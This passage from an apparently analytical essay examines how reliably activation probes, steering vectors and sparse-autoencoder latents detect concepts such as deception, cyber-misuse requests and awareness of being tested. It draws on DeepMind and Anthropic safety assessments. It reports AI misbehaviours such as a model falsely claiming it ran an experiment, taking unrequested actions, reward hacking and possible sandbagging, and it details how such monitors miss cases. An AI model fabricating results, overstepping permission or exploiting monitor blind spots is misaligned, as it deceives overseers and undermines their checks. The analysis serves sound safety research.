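| Next-token scores on one prompt can't single out v if some direction has no effect | The theorem, for small pushes |
| The same vectors are equivalent on every prompt | An assumption that all prompts share an invisible direction |
| Invisible directions fill most of the activation space | An estimate of where activations vary, which doesn't measure their effect on outputs |
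| Extra components barely change trait scores | Experiments at the middle layers of two models, with exceptions |
| Constraints such as sparsity would make steering vectors identifiable | Untested in this study |

The estimate in the third row comes from activations on 200 prompts. If each prompt contributed one activation, the activations could vary along at most 199 directions, so most of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have appeared unused even if the model used them.

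### An experiment that separates the explanations

Interventions are still stronger evidence than correlations because they can show that the model uses a direction, not just that the direction correlates with a label. They can also separate the possible causes of a side effect if researchers measure several concepts, change one concept at a time in the input, and state their predictions beforehand.

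In the running example, the researcher needs to add two things to the usual steering experiment. One is a pair of prompts that differ only in whether the model has a reason to deceive, and neither gives it a character to play. The other is an independent measure of role-play, such as ratings by people who read the replies. The researcher should first check these ratings on replies that are deceptive but not in character. The table gives the predicted change in role-play for each one-unit increase in deception.

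| Explanation | Steering, original measure | Deception changed in the prompt, original measure | Steering, independent measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure direction, no link, clean measure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed direction | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Link in later layers | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mixed measure | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Steering, when evaluated with the original measure, only distinguishes a pure direction from the other explanations. Changing the prompt distinguishes a mixed direction from a link or a mixed measure. Using the independent measure distinguishes a mixed measure from a mixed direction or a link.

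The three results equal b + g + m, g + m and b + g, so they can also separate causes that act together. Subtracting the second from the first gives b, and subtracting the third from the first gives m. Subtracting both b and m from the first leaves the link, g. This works only if the effects add, so the push should be small. Siu and colleagues found that side effects often more than doubled when they removed their limit on how much steering could disturb unrelated text.

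Fixing predictions beforehand matters because researchers can choose among many layers, strengths and behaviours, and some combination will look selective by chance. Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance that a direction had to steer at least 10% better than the difference in means to count as an improvement. The largest gain for truthfulness was 9.6%, so they recorded a failure. Predictions are most informative where the hypotheses disagree. Zhao and colleagues, for example, used a question to which harmfulness and refusal should lead to opposite answers.

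The experiment can't show whether a link lies before or after the layer where the researcher steers. Removing role-play's direction from the steering vector can help, because the side effect should disappear if the link comes earlier and persist if it comes later. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) uses this method to compare how models describe their attitude to risk with the risks they take. Two kinds of steering kept 97% and 92% of their effects on risk-taking after the self-report directions were removed, so those directions explain little of the effects.

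Removing one of two very similar directions is less reliable because doing so also removes much of the second. Making trait directions perpendicular is risky for the same reason. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between its vectors for coordination and power, and makes them perpendicular before steering. If 0.87 is their cosine similarity, removing one vector's direction from the other would discard about three-quarters of the other's squared length.

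Unmeasured concepts also remain a problem. A direction that mixes deception with French passes every test in the table if no prompt varies the language and no measure detects it. Prompts also can't always change one concept alone. For example, no prompt can make an honest model agree sycophantically about a fact without also making it lie.

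## How AI developers use such readings in their own safety assessments

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic searched for safety-related concepts inside Claude 3 Sonnet, a model the company was already selling. Besides latents for lying and sycophancy, they found others they labelled secrecy, manipulation, biding one's time and treacherous turns. They chose these labels by reading the text on which each latent fired most strongly, and most of that text was about people. The "treacherous turns" latent, for example, fired on text about a bait-and-switch in a company takeover and about prosecutors who break their word. The SAEs' training data contained no chats between a user and an assistant. Such a latent could fire because Claude was reading about a betrayal, describing one or committing one.

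To exclude correlated concepts, the researchers often compared prompts that contained the concept with prompts that did not, and dropped latents that fired on both. This only rules out concepts that someone thought to include in the second set. They also steered Claude by changing the values of latents. Setting the secrecy latent to five times its highest observed value made Claude plan to lie to the user. In another test, they told Claude to forget a word. Models of this type can't do that, but Claude claimed it had. A latent for internal conflict was active just before the reply, and amplifying it made Claude reveal the word. But people and models can also be conflicted without lying, so this latent would probably be a poor lie detector.

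The latents that activated on questions about Claude itself included some for destructive AI. Templeton and colleagues warned that this doesn't imply the model has malicious goals, because the same latent might also be active when a model explains that its training made it harmless. They reported no decision that depended on their catalogue of latents, and said they had not shown that any of the latents were useful for safety.

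This ambiguity matters less when a developer only needs to predict misbehaviour, for example to pick out conversations for review, than when the developer needs to identify a concept, for example to claim that a model knows it is being tested.

### Detecting requests for cyberattacks

The best-documented use of activation readings for prediction comes from Google DeepMind. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the misuse probes that the company now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini.

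The obvious correlated concept is computer security as a topic, since students and defenders ask about many of the same things as attackers. To separate the two concepts, a probe needs examples of one without the other, so the researchers included "hard negatives", harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how hackers breached the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Security experts wrote or selected the short hard negatives and labelled them. The researchers used some hard negatives for training and others for testing.

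The table shows the share of test examples that each of three detectors got wrong. The linear probe averages its scores over all tokens. The selected probe is a small neural network that scores windows of ten tokens and takes the highest score. The last column gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify the request.

| Test examples | Linear probe | Selected probe | Prompted Gemini |
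|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security requests | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attack requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests inside very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that emerge over a conversation | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The selected probe flags 91% of short attack requests and 7% of harmless security requests, so its score depends on much more than the topic. But it flags harmless security requests almost ten times as often as ordinary coding requests, which suggests that the topic still raises the score.

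The linear probe fails on long prompts for a different reason. A short attack request hardly changes an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens, however well the probe's direction represents misuse. Using the highest-scoring window instead of the average mostly solves this.

Kramár and colleagues deliberately tolerated some confusion between harmful requests and the topic of security. In their overall error score, wrongly flagging ordinary requests counts 25 times as much as wrongly flagging harmless security requests. They set the threshold using examples that included no harmless security requests.

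This choice makes sense for the purpose. Suppose that 1% of a million harmless requests are about security. At the selected probe's error rates, the security requests would cause about 670 false alarms and the others about 6,900, so removing every trace of the topic from the probe would eliminate less than a tenth of the false alarms. Someone who works in security would still trigger the probe with about one request in 15, but a second model can check the cases where the probe is uncertain. When the researchers passed the 8% of requests on which the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

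Expert labels are expensive, and the alternatives can reintroduce confusion between the correlated concepts. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) trained its probes on labels assigned by a language model. If that model tends to mistake security topics for misuse, the probes will learn the mistake and the test labels will contain it too. The researchers also left unlabelled passages out of both training and evaluation. If those passages were the ambiguous ones, the probes would make more errors on real traffic than in the test.

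AI developers are also interested in using probe scores to train models. A direction that mixes concepts would do more harm in that case, because training a model to lower its score on a probe that partly detects security topics could make the model avoid those topics.

### Searching training transcripts

Anthropic has used SAE latents to search large numbers of transcripts. *Section 4b*, a chapter of an unofficial online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the method. (A system card is the report on a model's tests that a developer publishes when it announces the model.) The company identified latents for deception, distress, awareness of being tested and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded). An automated process then regularly sampled transcripts from the later part of the model's training and used these latents to flag some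 of them.

Another chapter, *White-Box Interpretability*, lists some of the latents' labels, including "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic trained the SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to estimate which latents affected the output. These estimates can't show whether the labels are right. A model writing a spy story or repairing a security flaw could plausibly activate all three latents.

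A deception latent can acceptably activate on a spy story if the latents only determine which transcripts someone reads, because the reader will notice that the transcript is fiction. Missed cases are a bigger problem, because nobody reads the transcripts on which feature absorption prevents a deception latent from activating.

### Whether a model knows it is being tested

Developers want to know whether a model behaves well in tests because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes probing the model's internal representations of being tested and suppressing them. Anthropic suppressed these representations in long simulated conversations and in honeypot scenarios, which tempt a model to misbehave.

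Anthropic again used SAE latents and other interpretability methods in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representations of being tested, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, while most other results changed little. Anthropic offered two possible explanations, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may behave worse in realistic conditions than in tests, or it may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, even in real conversations.

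A third possibility is that the suppressed directions contain some suspicion of misuse as well as awareness of being tested. Test scenarios often involve suspicious requests, so the two concepts are likely to be correlated in any data used to find the directions. As thezvi remarks, it shouldn't be very hard to check whether the model uses the same strategy in realistic conditions. One way would be to suppress the directions on misuse requests from ordinary traffic as well.

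| Explanation | Effect on misuse requests that look like tests | Effect on misuse requests from ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| The model behaves better because it recognises the test | More cooperation | Little change |
| Wondering about tests helps it recognise any misuse | More cooperation | More cooperation |
| The directions also contain suspicion of misuse | More cooperation | More cooperation |

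This experiment can't distinguish the last two explanations, but if either is correct, the higher cooperation under suppression isn't evidence that the model behaves worse outside tests.

Steering's small effect on other behaviours is weak reassurance. According to thezvi, steering made the model mention being tested less often but had less effect on awareness that it didn't express. Any remaining awareness could have kept the model's behaviour unchanged.

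By November 2026, Anthropic was reporting scores for this awareness. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the readings were evidence connecting the awareness to a particular choice the audited model made. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

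The forum user cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The objection is fair, because a judge that infers a connection from the readings hasn't tested it. To test it, Anthropic would have to suppress the awareness or remove the cues that reveal the test, then see whether the model's choice changes.

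The scores are also limited because every transcript in the audit was a test, so these transcripts would not expose a pipeline that found awareness of testing everywhere. The pipeline could be checked by also running it on ordinary conversations, including fiction and real attempts at misuse. Without that comparison, the rise from 32% to 43% could mean that models notice tests more often, that they more often find requests artificial or suspicious, or that the investigator finds more to report. cheema notes that Anthropic does acknowledge that this awareness affects its confidence in its models' safety, so the score has some influence on the overall assessment.

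The same problem arises with readings taken during training. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, about 24% of training episodes involved hidden awareness of being graded in certain coding environments with a high risk that the model would exploit the grader. This awareness reportedly affected how the model presented its work but not the code itself. Again, the model really was being graded. Programmers also expect tests and code reviews in ordinary work, so some of these readings may reflect only the expectation that someone will check the code. Readings from similar tasks in everyday use would show how common that expectation is.

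### Fabrication and knowing wrongdoing

Anthropic's later assessments also use a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns an activation into a written explanation and is trained to reconstruct the activation from that explanation. As with an SAE, accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the explanation names the right concept, and fluent wording can make a reading seem more precise than it is.

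Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a Claude-based investigator that used an NLA to look for places where the model's internal state differed from what it wrote. The investigator examined transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and the activations all came from an early version of the model. Claude sorted the findings into patterns, which people then reviewed.

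In one example, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that, in its own runs, the second version "wins decisively". The model had no way to run code in that session, so one could tell the claim was false without reading its activations. The NLA added the explanation that the model was "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

If that explanation is right, the activation represented that the model was making the result up. But it might only have represented that no tools were available and that the text was a plausible set of testing notes. The NLA could then have combined the two into an account of fabrication. A useful control would put the same sentence in a session where the model had run the simulation, and in a story about a programmer who invents results, but Anthropic doesn't describe one.

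Another example came from a simulated conversation in which the model supported a user for many months and the user became dependent on it. The model behaved well, but the NLA described the exchange as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". Nobody in the conversation had mentioned graders, so the NLA wasn't just repeating the text. But the conversation was in fact synthetic, and the model may have recognised that without believing that someone would grade its reply. Much later, the model briefly considered in its written reasoning whether the scenario was a role-play or a consistency test, which supports the idea that it recognised artificial text more than the idea that it expected to be graded. Anthropic reports no comparison with a real conversation of this kind.

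Two of the other patterns show most clearly why developers need to identify the concept. In one, the model took a consequential action that the user hadn't requested, but internally represented the user as having approved it. In the other, the model did something that it represented as wrong or against the rules, and described it as routine. A developer might respond to the first by training the model to check for permission, while the second raises doubts about the model's honesty. Both can involve an unauthorised action, so a reading that only detected that permission was at issue would fit either pattern.

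Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern. It investigated only flagged transcripts and doesn't report how often the NLA produces similar explanations for unremarkable ones. People can use the explanations as leads without knowing this rate, since they can often check a lead against the transcript, as with the game. To support a claim that the model knowingly broke a rule, they would need the rate and examples in which the model broke the same rule by mistake.

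In the same document, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low". It cited recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations as the reason, so this decision didn't depend on the NLA.

### Evidence that a model is not deceiving

The most demanding use would be to treat the absence of a deception reading as evidence that a model is honest. Templeton and colleagues hoped in 2024 that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", a way to check whether a model that seems safe in training will be safe in use. They added that the readings would first have to stay reliable on unfamiliar data.

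A silent detector is only informative if it usually fires when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues could estimate how often a concept was present when its latent fired, but found it harder to measure how often the latent fired when the concept was present. Kramár and colleagues could measure this for cyberattacks because an expert can usually recognise an attack request by reading it. Strategic deception has no comparable set of labelled examples, so a developer can't measure what share of lies its latents or probes miss.

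To check whether Mythos 5.1 was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous capabilities, Anthropic had a grader model read 500 transcripts from biological and chemical weapons tests and 300 from cybersecurity tests. Anthropic reported no sign of underperformance that would have affected the results. Because this check didn't use activations, it avoided the problem of directions that mix correlated concepts, but it could only find deception that showed in the text.
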